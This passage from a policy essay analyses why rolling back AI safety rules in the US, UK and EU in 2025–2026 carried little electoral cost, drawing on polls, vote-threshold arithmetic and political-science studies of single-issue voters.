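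An answer of "more likely" also doesn't show how likely someone was to begin with. A loyal Democrat can truthfully say that a statement makes them more likely to support a Republican if their chance of doing so rises from 1 percent to 2. A loyal Republican can give the same answer about a candidate they were always going to vote for. Neither has changed their vote, and a politician can lose an election over an issue only if it changes votes.

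Other answers in the poll suggest that many voters would have had trouble acting on their views. Asked whom they trusted more on AI, 32 percent chose Biden, 29 percent chose Trump and 36 percent were not sure. AIPI also reported that 73 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue for them as it developed, while the other 27 percent expected it to become less important, so the published results have no category for people who expected no change. It is also even easier for people to say they will care later than to say they care now. AIPI acknowledged that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics".

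Schuman's results on guns show how little such hypothetical questions can reveal. Opponents of gun permits were only slightly ahead of supporters when he asked how much a candidate's position on permits mattered to their vote, but they were more than four times as likely to have both written and given money. Only 3 percent of supporters had done both, after decades of public argument about guns. For AI, little more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the share was probably even smaller. AIPI could have learned more by asking its voters whether they had ever written to an official about AI or donated to a group that worked on it.

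## Political cost: how many votes would have had to move

A majority can make an official pay for dropping a popular rule, but only with the votes of people who meet four conditions:

1. They learn of the decision.
2. They blame the official responsible, and can vote against that official or the official's party.
3. They think someone else on the ballot would do better.
4. They care more about the decision than about everything else their one vote has to cover.

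Few voters could have met all four after Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025.

### Testing the conditions on January 2025

Only 41 percent of voters had heard anything about Trump's order on Medicare drug prices by early February. Drug prices directly affect far more people than reports from AI developers do, so probably far fewer voters had heard about the AI order.

General awareness of AI doesn't fill this gap. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens, found that 78 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in early 2026. But people can read about chatbots every week without learning that AI reporting duties exist.

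Trump signed the revocation of Biden's order himself, without Congress, so voters should have found it easy to assign blame. But the Constitution bars him from winning a third term, so angry voters could punish only other Republicans. Their next national chance to do so was the congressional election of 3 November 2026, more than 21 months later. Republicans running for Congress could truthfully say they had never voted on the order.

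Trump had also promised the repeal before the 2024 election, so voters who knew of the promise and hated it could already have voted against him. He had no votes to lose among those who did, and those who voted for him anyway had shown that they cared more about something else. The repeal could surprise only Trump voters who wanted the order and had not heard of the promise. There may have been many of them, but they were also the least likely to notice the repeal.

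Many voters did not see a large difference between Trump and Kamala Harris on AI, although in 2024 Brookings' *How Harris and Trump differ on tech policy* described a "vast gulf" between their approaches to technology. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas, 24 percent answered "about the same" on AI regulation, more than in any other area. The share was 22 percent among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration and 10 or 11 percent on the economy.

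Most people who identified with a party did see a difference, though, and usually thought their own side would do better. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats thought Harris would have done better, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points wider. The 8 percent matters more for Trump's party, because although more than half of Republicans in the same survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, hardly any thought a Democratic president would have done better.

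The condition about priorities was probably the hardest to meet. AI ranked near the bottom of voters' concerns, so few people would have put it ahead of prices or immigration.

### Working out the threshold

The number of voters who must meet all four conditions depends mainly on how close the election is. Suppose a candidate wins a two-candidate race with a share *w* of the vote and a lead of *m*, and a share *p* of the candidate's voters favour the rule the candidate has dropped.

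A voter who switches takes one vote from the party and gives one to its opponent, which closes the gap by two. To tie the race, the party therefore has to lose *m*/2 of all votes. The people who might switch over the rule make up *w* × *p* of all votes. Dividing one by the other gives the fraction of them who must switch:

*f* = (*m*/2) / (*w* × *p*)

A reasonable value for *p* is 64 percent, the share of Republicans who supported Biden's order in 2023. In 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that the same share of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

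If a party wins a race by 52 to 48, 2 in every 100 voters would have to switch to its opponent to erase the 4-point lead. The 64 percent of the party's voters who favour the rule make up about 33 in every 100 voters (0.52 × 0.64), so about 6 percent of them would have to switch.

Supporters of the rule could also stay home. The party would then lose a vote without its opponent gaining one, so twice as many people would have to stay home as switch sides to change the result. The table shows both thresholds for several election results, again assuming 64 percent support.

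| Result | Percent of the party's rule supporters who must switch | Percent who must stay home instead | Switchers per 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 52 to 48 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 55 to 45 | 14 | 28 | 5 |
| 60 to 40 | 26 | 52 | 10 |

These figures are only illustrative. They assume that only two candidates run, nobody changes their vote for any other reason, the rollback wins the party no new votes, and Republicans in polls hold the same views as Republican voters. They also treat the election as a single contest, although Americans elect Congress in separate states and districts.

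The threshold depends less on the exact level of support than on the margin of victory. If *p* is 53 percent, the share of Republicans who told the Annenberg pollsters that the government had done too little on AI, the threshold in a 52 to 48 race is 7 percent. In a January 2026 survey of 2,830 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (2026), 76 percent of Republicans supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, and using that figure lowers the threshold to 5 percent. The 23-point difference in support therefore changes the threshold by about two points, while raising the winner's share of the vote from 52 to 55 percent more than doubles it.

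Awareness makes a much bigger difference. If only one in five of the party's voters who supported the rules had heard about the rollback, 30 percent of those who had heard would have had to switch to the opponent to turn a 52 to 48 win into a tie.

### Votes that a rollback wins

A rollback can also attract voters who disliked the rule. The 4.6 to 1 ratio from Hill's model applies here too. Supporters of Biden's order outnumbered opponents 69 to 15, so the votes gained would offset the votes lost only if opponents were 4.6 times as likely as supporters to change their vote over it. If 2 percent of supporters would do so, about 9 percent of opponents would have to as well.

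This ratio uses the whole electorate, but a party can't lose people who already vote against it or win people who already vote for it. In the 52 to 48 race, the party could lose about 33 of every 100 voters over the order. If 15 percent of the other side's voters opposed the order, the party could win about 7, which happens to give a ratio of about 4.6 again. Democrats were probably less likely than average to oppose an order from Biden, so the true ratio for a Republican was probably higher.

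The ratio also depends heavily on what the official attacks and, as in January 2025, an agency was an easier target than safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute survey, voters supported the bill on safety tests by 76 to 10, a ratio of 7.6. They supported a law to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent by 49 to 23, a ratio of only 2.1. The Center is the government body that tests AI systems for security risks.

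### Who the switchers would have to be

In the 52 to 48 race, 6 percent of the party's rule supporters is 2 percent of all voters, or almost 4 percent of the party's own voters. Even that many could be hard to find, because they all have to be people who voted for the party, wanted the rule, and would now vote for the other side because of it.

The voters most likely to have switched over AI were probably the 8 percent of Republicans who thought Harris would have done better on AI regulation. If all of them had voted Republican, nearly half would have had to change their vote over AI alone. Some probably hadn't voted Republican. In the AI Policy Institute's January 2026 survey, 5 percent of Republicans who voted in 2024 said they had chosen Harris. The two surveys define Republicans differently, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, but the group that preferred Harris on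 AI regulation and still voted Republican looks very small.

Where these voters live matters too. Two percent of voters could decide a close Senate race, but if they all lived in districts that Republicans won by 30 points, nobody would lose a seat. A politician also has to know that these voters exist, and a poll that finds 64 percent support doesn't show which few supporters would change their vote.

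### One vote for many issues

*Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) explains how policy on an issue can end up far from what the majority wants even when voters freely choose between candidates. Each citizen has one vote, but the winner decides many issues.

In a hypothetical election, 100 voters all choose a candidate by economic policy, with 52 preferring the Republican and 48 the Democrat. If 69 of them want an AI safety rule and the Republican opposes it, the Republican still wins 52 to 48. This can happen without voter error or bribery, because the 69 have no way to express their view on AI without also voting on the economy.

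In one of the models in Besley and Coate's technical appendix, the majority group within each party chooses its candidate, and the only stable outcome is that each group picks someone who shares its views on both the main issue and the second one. If American parties worked this way, the Republicans should have nominated a supporter of Biden's order, because most Republican voters told pollsters they supported it. Instead they nominated Trump, who had promised to cancel it. The likely reason is that voters also choose a nominee with a single vote, and AI hardly figured in that choice either.

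Besley and Coate discuss citizens' initiatives as a remedy, because a ballot measure lets people vote on a single issue. The United States has no national ballot measures, so voters could not use this remedy on a federal order. A separate vote also has a drawback for supporters of AI regulation, because it gives opponents a reason to campaign on the details, as opponents of background checks for gun buyers did.

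### When a small group is enough

Bundling makes it harder for an ordinary majority to influence policy, but some voters choose on one issue alone. *How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2006) builds a model around these voters and tests it on environmental policy in American states.

Most voters in the model care only about public spending. A few "green" voters care only about getting an environmental policy, and a few "brown" voters care only about stopping it. Everyone knows where politicians stand on spending, but not what they privately think about the environment. A governor who dislikes the environmental policy may therefore adopt it anyway to win green votes. In simplified notation, this is worthwhile when

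Δ*P* × *V* > *C*

where Δ*P* is the increase in the governor's chance of re-election, *V* is the value of another term, and *C* is the personal cost of acting against the governor's own views. Δ*P* is larger when one group of single-issue voters clearly outnumbers the other and when the main contest is close. In a governor's last permitted term *V* is zero, so the governor does as they please.

List and Sturm tested this by comparing governors who could run again with governors who could not. They used state spending on wildlife, forests, parks and other natural resources from 1970 to 2000, which made up about 1.8 percent of state spending. They classified the eight states with the highest membership in three large environmental groups as green.

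In those states, governors who could not run again spent about 20 percent less on the environment if their last race had been very close. In the other states, they spent about 9 percent more. Governors had apparently been pleasing whichever single-issue group was stronger, and stopped when they no longer needed its votes. The difference disappeared among governors who had won with roughly 65 to 70 percent of the vote.

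Membership in the environmental groups ranged from 0.25 percent of the population in Mississippi to just over 2 percent in Vermont, so a bloc of about the size needed in the 52 to 48 example may be enough to influence a governor. But membership may partly reflect a much larger number of sympathisers who never joined, and List and Sturm had no direct count of voters on the anti-environmental side.

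The model fits Trump's position in January 2025 well. He could not run again, so no bloc of voters could have offered him another term. But the term limit can't explain why he promised the repeal in December 2023, when he had an election ahead of him and *V* was as large as it would ever be. He evidently did not expect the promise to lose him many votes.

### Senators before an election

*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar idea in the US Senate. Senators serve six years, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so researchers can compare votes on the same bill between senators who will soon face voters and those who have years to wait. They can also check whether the same senator votes differently as an election approaches.

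They chose three issues that only a minority of voters care about intensely. They judged the strongest single-issue group to be gun-rights supporters on guns, and people who want more protection on the environment. Abortion has committed groups of similar strength on both sides. If senators fear these groups, Democrats should move toward gun rights before an election, Republicans should move toward environmental protection, and neither party should move on abortion.

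The results matched these predictions. Democratic senators were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights in the last two years of their terms, and about 10 points more likely when the researchers followed individual senators over time. Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, cast his only vote for gun rights in 2008, the one time a gun bill came up when he was close to re-election. Republicans were only about 2 points more likely to vote for environmental protection late in their terms, and the evidence was weaker when the researchers followed individual senators. Votes on abortion did not change.

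Senators did not shift on guns or the environment if they were retiring, held very safe seats, or came from states where the single-issue group was very small or very large. A senator can ignore a very small group but has to side with a very large one throughout the term.

None of these issues ranked high among the public's concerns, so AI's low ranking alone did not make it safe for politicians to ignore. AI lacked a known bloc of voters who would punish politicians over that issue alone. Without one, Bouton and colleagues' model predicts that politicians will follow their own views or their party's, even shortly before an election.

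### Evidence that elections matter less

*When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) found much weaker effects of elections among state legislators. It compared 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 state laws with the results in their own districts when citizens challenged those laws in referendums. Referendum results avoid a weakness of opinion polls because voters are deciding on the actual law.

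Legislators voted with their district 93 percent of the time when their ideology matched the district's view, and 28 percent of the time when the two conflicted. Those from closely contested districts were barely more likely to follow their voters. Legislators in their last permitted term were 1 to 3 points less likely to follow their voters, a difference that could be due to chance. An approaching election made no difference.

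Some legislators knowingly defied their voters. In 2000 Alaska's legislature overrode a voter initiative, approved less than four years earlier, that banned hunting wolves with the help of aircraft. Legislators could look up how their own districts had voted on the initiative. Voters then rejected the new law in 29 of the 40 House districts.

When district support for a law rose from 40 to 60 percent, a legislator ideologically opposed to it became about 30 percentage points more likely to vote for it. But a change in the legislator's own ideology had a larger effect. Matsusaka also cites several studies of whether politicians lost votes by defying their constituents. These studies typically found a loss, but one too small to give politicians a strong incentive to obey.

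This seems to contradict the findings on governors and senators. The results may differ partly because voters know much less about their state legislators, who therefore have less to fear. The studies also measured different things, since Matsusaka checked whether politicians followed the majority, while Bouton and colleagues checked whether they followed a committed minority. A Democratic senator who turns against gun control before an election is often moving away from the majority. So the pressure that elections put on politicians may come mostly from people who vote on a single issue.

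That would be bad news for supporters of Biden's order, who had a large majority but no such bloc. It would also mean they did not need to persuade more people. Politicians would have worried more about a few percent of existing supporters becoming single-issue voters in competitive states than about support rising from 69 to 80 percent.

### Votes that officials only fear losing

Latent public opinion can also change an official's decision before any votes move. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of Congress know most voters are not watching, but still consider what those voters would think if someone told them about a decision.

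According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, a legislator estimates how many people might come to care about a decision, which side they would take and how strongly. The legislator then considers how likely these potential preferences are to become real. Arnold argued that this is more likely when the effects are large, come soon and fall on people close to one another, and when someone is available to complain loudly.

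The revocation had almost none of these features. Ordinary people could see no change, and any harm was distant, uncertain and unlikely to fall on one town or one group of workers. The order's supporters also lacked an effective complainer like Ralph Nader, the notes' example.

Arnold also explained that politicians try to avoid blame by making it hard for voters to trace a decision to its effects, for instance by placing an unpopular measure inside a much larger bill. Trump's list of 78 revocations had a similar effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Although the list clearly carried his signature, voters could easily miss the AI order among the other 77 items.

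Politicians may worry more than they need to about traceability, which is whether voters can connect a policy's effects to them. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments that tested Arnold's idea on legislators and the public. The legislators responded to traceability, but the voters were indifferent to it when judging policies. If this holds outside surveys, fear of blame can restrain politicians even when voters would not have blamed them.

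Latent opinion can matter even when voters show no anger. Suppose a senator thinks there is a one in ten chance that a serious AI accident will happen before the next election, make a rollback widely known, and cause the senator to lose the seat for supporting it. Supporting the rollback then lowers the senator's chance of re-election by ten percentage points, even if no voter is thinking about AI today. Whether that risk stops the senator depends on what they would gain from the rollback.

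The 21-month gap gave voters plenty of time to forget the revocation, but also left more time for an accident or a rival's campaign to remind them of it. Trump could largely ignore both possibilities for himself, though his party's candidates could not.

Latent opinion also makes political cost hard to observe. If an official drops a plan for fear of losing votes, public opinion has changed the decision, but no election result will show it. Rollbacks come mostly from officials who weren't afraid of losing votes, so it isn't surprising that few of them do. The lack of visible punishment after January 2025 is therefore good evidence that Trump judged his own risk correctly, but weak evidence that every politician could have done the same.

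### Why primaries lower the threshold

A Republican voter who wants AI safety rules has to give up a lot on other issues to vote for a Democrat. In a primary, where voters choose their party's nominee, they can support another Republican with similar positions on taxes and abortion. Even a weak preference on AI can then decide their vote, and they don't have to consider whether Democrats would handle AI better.

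Republican voters would also have had a plausible alternative within their own party. POLITICO's *Poll* (May 2026) described open disagreement over Trump's AI agenda and reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was trying to pass an AI "bill of rights". Dean Ball, who helped design the poll on California's bill and later was the lead author of the White House's AI plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters largely did not accept that having no regulation was best.

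It also takes fewer voters to change the result of a primary. Suppose a district casts 300,000 votes in a general election and 60,000 in the Republican primary. A 52 to 48 race becomes a tie if 2 percent of voters switch sides, which is 6,000 people in the general election but only 1,200 in the primary. In Arnold's account, as summarized by Wikisum, legislators give extra weight to their consistent supporters, so they would have particular reason to notice if those supporters were unhappy.

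If the incumbent is far ahead, a primary no longer takes fewer switched votes than a close general election. A challenger who would otherwise lose the primary by 60 to 40 has to win over 6,000 people, as many as in the close general election, and one who would lose by 70 to 30 has to win over 12,000. Primaries are most dangerous to an incumbent who already has a serious opponent, and AI as an issue could then move the last few votes that opponent needs.

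Republican opinion would probably have favoured a challenger who supported AI rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by June and July 2026, 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 9 percent thought it had done too much. Primary voters also tend to be older, and in the AI Policy Institute's January 2024 poll, 84 percent of voters aged 65 and over preferred a candidate who would regulate AI. But the Annenberg survey found little difference by age, so the advantage from older voters may be small.

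Primaries could also discourage Republicans from defending AI rules. Many Republican primary voters were loyal to Trump, and a Republican member of Congress who opposed him on AI risked facing a challenger he endorsed. In early 2025 that threat was much more believable than a challenge over a reporting requirement few voters had heard of.

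## The Paris summit and public opinion in Britain and Europe

Some of the reasons Trump could safely drop Biden's AI order are specific to the United States. He could not run again, voters had only one realistic alternative to his party, and Republicans who disagreed with him risked a primary challenge. Britain and the European Union (EU) have different political systems, but from February 2025 their governments also retreated from some of their plans for AI, even though surveys there found large majorities in favour of regulation.

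### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the same week Biden signed his order. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology, and made non-binding promises to share research and develop risk-based policies.

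The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises, this time from companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 AI firms made voluntary safety commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies were to publish details before the next summit, in France.

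President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-host. The organisers had dropped "safety" from the summit's title. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, gave priority to wider access to AI, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. It included "safe" in a list of seven qualities that AI should have.

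The statement praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments, but did not mention catastrophic harm or the risk thresholds that companies had promised to publish before the Paris summit. The only risks it promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, as did the EU and the African Union Commission, but the United States and Britain refused.

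### Two refusals

The Law Gazette noted that the American government did not explain its refusal, but Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit left little doubt about its views. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Spectator's *Read* quotes him as saying that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

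Vance also warned other governments that America would not accept them "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said some were reportedly considering. His examples were the EU's rules on online content and data protection, which have little to do with tests of advanced AI models.

Trump's term limit does not easily explain the speech, because Vance could still run for president. If Vance had feared the majority who support AI safety rules, he would probably not have dismissed AI safety in front of the world's press. He was more careful about jobs, which are closer to voters' daily concerns, and promised that AI would make workers more productive and never replace human beings.

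Britain gave almost the opposite reason for refusing to sign. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. Five months later, Baroness Twycross, a minister, repeated these reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025).

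Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal to sign undercut Britain's credibility on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

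People worried about the most advanced AI were unhappy with the summit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI risks that grew out of the Bletchley summit, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, both called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. People who shared their view had no obvious reason to be angry with Britain for rejecting the statement. Britain's explanation sounded like a demand for a stronger statement, so its later decisions are better evidence of a change in policy than the rejection is.

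### What Britain and the EU did next

On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept testing advanced models, so the change was narrower than the new name suggests.

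The failure to introduce an AI law was a bigger retreat. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won a large majority in the House of Commons, but eighteen months later it had not proposed a bill. Parker recounts in *Great public expectations* that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, then ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for such a law.

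Britain is a useful contrast with the United States. Trump had promised to cancel an AI safety rule and could argue that voters had approved his plan. Labour had promised to create one and had enough seats to pass it alone, so neither a mandate against regulation nor a deadlocked legislature can explain why it did not pass one.

The EU's first retreat also came in the week of the summit. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, announced that it would withdraw a 2022 proposal to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. It saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, which had not become law, so the withdrawal left existing rules unchanged.

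The EU kept its main AI law, the AI Act, but with delays. The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025. The European Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 (ECIJA, *The Council gives the green light to the digital omnibus package*, 2026), and the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, adopted them on 29 June.

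Under the new law, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices, according to the Council's announcement. The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban took effect in December 2026. European politicians were evidently willing to add a rule when the harm was easy to picture.

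They also left in place the part of the Act closest to Biden's reporting duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. More AI safety rules therefore applied in the EU after the Paris summit than before it.

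The delay also had a practical cause. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only given itself more time. The EU is therefore a weaker parallel to the American rollback than Britain is.

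### What people in Britain and the EU wanted

The best British evidence comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The first, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), took place in November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The second, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), drew participants at random from a randomly recruited panel, and 62 percent of those invited took part. Its interviews ended less than three months before the Paris summit.

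The table sets the main results beside those of two later polls.

| Survey | Sample | What people chose or supported | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, November 2022 | Over 4,000 adults in Britain | Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI | 62 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, October–November 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | The same | 72 |
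| The same | The same | It is important that government or regulators can stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product | 88 |
| YouGov for ControlAI, published February 2025 | 2,344 adults | Developers must prove that systems are safe before release | 87 |
| The same | The same | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, published December 2025 | Nationally representative | An independent AI regulator with enforcement powers | 89 |

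The 72 percent figure is the share of respondents who said "laws and regulations" would make them more comfortable with AI, which is not quite the same as support for regulation. They could choose as many answers as they liked from a list, so choosing this one didn't require them to give up anything. The 28 percent who left it out may not have opposed regulation. Much of the survey also concerned uses such as facial recognition and welfare decisions rather than the most advanced models. The ten-point rise is more informative because both surveys offered the same answer, though the first covered Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom.

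Regulation had support on both the left and the right, as it did in the United States. The National Centre for Social Research (2025) analysed the 2024 answers and found that 76 percent of people with left-wing views and 70 percent of those with right-wing views chose laws and regulations. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, income and education, but income and digital skills mattered more than political outlook.

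ControlAI, which sponsored the YouGov poll, campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, so the results need the same caution as AIPI's. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported them in TIME four days before the summit opened. The 87 percent who wanted developers to prove safety first is well above the 65 percent AIPI found for a similar rule among American voters in 2023. The polls differed in wording and date, but nothing in them suggests that Britons wanted less regulation than Americans did. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) shows that 74 percent also supported giving the government's AI institute the powers of a regulator, but the government renamed the institute without giving it those powers.

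The December 2025 poll described in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* had unlucky timing for the government. Hersey (2025) noted in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that it came out a day after the minister had in effect dismissed a general AI bill.

The nearest EU-wide equivalent is a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey, one of the European Commission's regular opinion polls. In it, 84 percent of people thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, while more than 60 percent viewed robots and AI at work positively. These answers show that caution was popular, but they concern employers rather than AI developers. A better test is Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, in which people generally chose safety over innovation.

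### How much it mattered to British voters

AI was not a leading political issue in Britain either. When Ipsos asked Britons in early 2025 to name the most important issues facing the country, the most common answers were the economy, immigration and the health service, as they had been for years.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* argues that strong views on AI are "increasingly shaping how people vote". It draws on focus groups and a December 2025 YouGov survey. But the survey was about AI, so it shares the weakness of similar American polls. A better test would be whether people who care about AI changed parties.

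Labour's poll ratings fell steeply after the election. That makes it harder to say that breaking its promise on AI lost it no support, because the loss of a few voters over AI would not be visible in so large a fall. But the public arguments during the fall were about taxes, welfare and immigration, and there is no sign that AI played a noticeable part.

In the 2024 survey, half of Britons felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27 percent felt they did. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) warned that the gap between policy and public expectations risked a backlash. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, the share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose only slightly, from 48 percent in October 2023 to 52 percent in June 2026.

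AI is most likely to become a bigger issue through jobs, since they would connect it to the economy. Six in ten people in the UK expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). A government could respond to that fear without placing any new safety duties on AI developers.

### American pressure and worries about growth

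The British case weakens any explanation that depends on American institutions. Britain has no term limits for prime ministers, and Labour supporters who wanted AI regulated could have turned to the Liberal Democrats or the Greens, a much smaller step than switching from Republican to Democrat. In many EU countries, proportional representation lets a party win seats with a few percent of the vote, which is how Green parties first turned the support of a committed minority into political power. No AI safety party of any size has done the same. Apparently, too few voters were willing to act on the issue even where they had ways to do so.

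But these countries were all dealing with the same American government, so they were not independent tests. Vance delivered his warning in person. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium that would hit both Britain and the EU, and the BBC reported that Britain did not plan to retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with Washington. Most of the largest AI companies are American, and Britain might have regulated the industry if Kamala Harris had won.

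There is firmer evidence for worries about growth as a cause, at least in the EU. The Council traces its changes to October 2024, before Trump won the election. European leaders called that month for action on two reports about the EU's economic weaknesses, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Macron defended AI rules at the Paris summit as necessary for trust, but he also said he wanted to cut red tape, as DW reported. American pressure may have sped up a change that Europe had already begun.

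Both explanations concern what governments wanted, but neither explains why public opinion didn't restrain them. A prime minister who expected to lose seats over AI would have had to weigh that loss against the risk of tariffs. Labour could break its promise with little political risk because few voters were likely to hold it responsible. The economy, unlike AI safety, was also among voters' main concerns, so ministers could believe, with some justification, that they were putting the public's priorities first.

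### Why summit statements are hard to punish

Governments can weaken a summit statement with even less political risk than an executive order. Biden's order created a legal duty that ended on a known date. The Bletchley and Paris statements were not binding, so no company could violate them and no inspections ended when governments lost interest. To see the change, voters would have had to compare two diplomatic documents issued fifteen months apart and notice that the second left out the warning about catastrophic harm.

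They would also have struggled to decide whom to blame. Dozens of governments agreed to the Paris statement, and each could say that it had accepted a compromise. France set the agenda, but British and German voters couldn't vote against Macron, and France's constitution barred him from seeking a third consecutive term. No parliament had to approve the text, so legislators had no voting record on it that a rival could use against them.

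Even a single-issue voter who followed the summit closely would have had trouble choosing a side. The countries that signed had endorsed a statement that contained little about the gravest risks. Britain had refused to sign, supposedly because the statement was too weak on security, but so had the United States, whose administration thought there was too much talk of safety.

Elections were also too far off to help. Britain did not have to hold a general election until 2029, when the next European Parliament elections were also due. Lord Effingham asked about the refusal in the British Parliament on 7 July 2025, and Baroness Twycross wrote her letter in reply, but both sit in the House of Lords, whose members are not elected by the public.

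## The defeat of the state-law moratorium

In May 2025, four months after Trump revoked Biden's order, House Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan. This time Congress did what most people told pollsters they wanted. The vote is therefore the best evidence from 2025 that public support for AI regulation could restrain politicians. But governors, attorneys general and well-organised campaigners wanted the same result, and they had far more contact with senators than ordinary voters did.

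### Seven weeks in Congress

The plan was a form of preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. Zweifel-Keegan reported for a privacy professionals' association that it first appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's part of a large budget bill, shortly before a committee session on 13 May. For ten years, it would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill text in *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* exempted laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI or helped companies deploy it. Congress offered no federal rules in place of state regulation.

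About 1,000 AI bills had passed or were pending in states and localities, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. On 22 May, the House passed the budget bill, which included the moratorium, by 215 votes to 214. The bill also contained Trump's tax cuts and immigration measures, so a Republican who disliked the moratorium could not vote against the bill without endangering the rest of Trump's agenda.

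State officials had already begun to object. On 16 May, Illinois's attorney general joined 39 others from both parties in a letter to Congress, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (2025). KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* reported that they called it "irresponsible" to stop all state action while Congress did nothing. Republican state legislators objected too. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had spent five years at Google, told Pluribus News that ten years was "a lifetime in technology", and Dan Knodl of Wisconsin said that Congress shouldn't handcuff the states when it could learn from their experiments.

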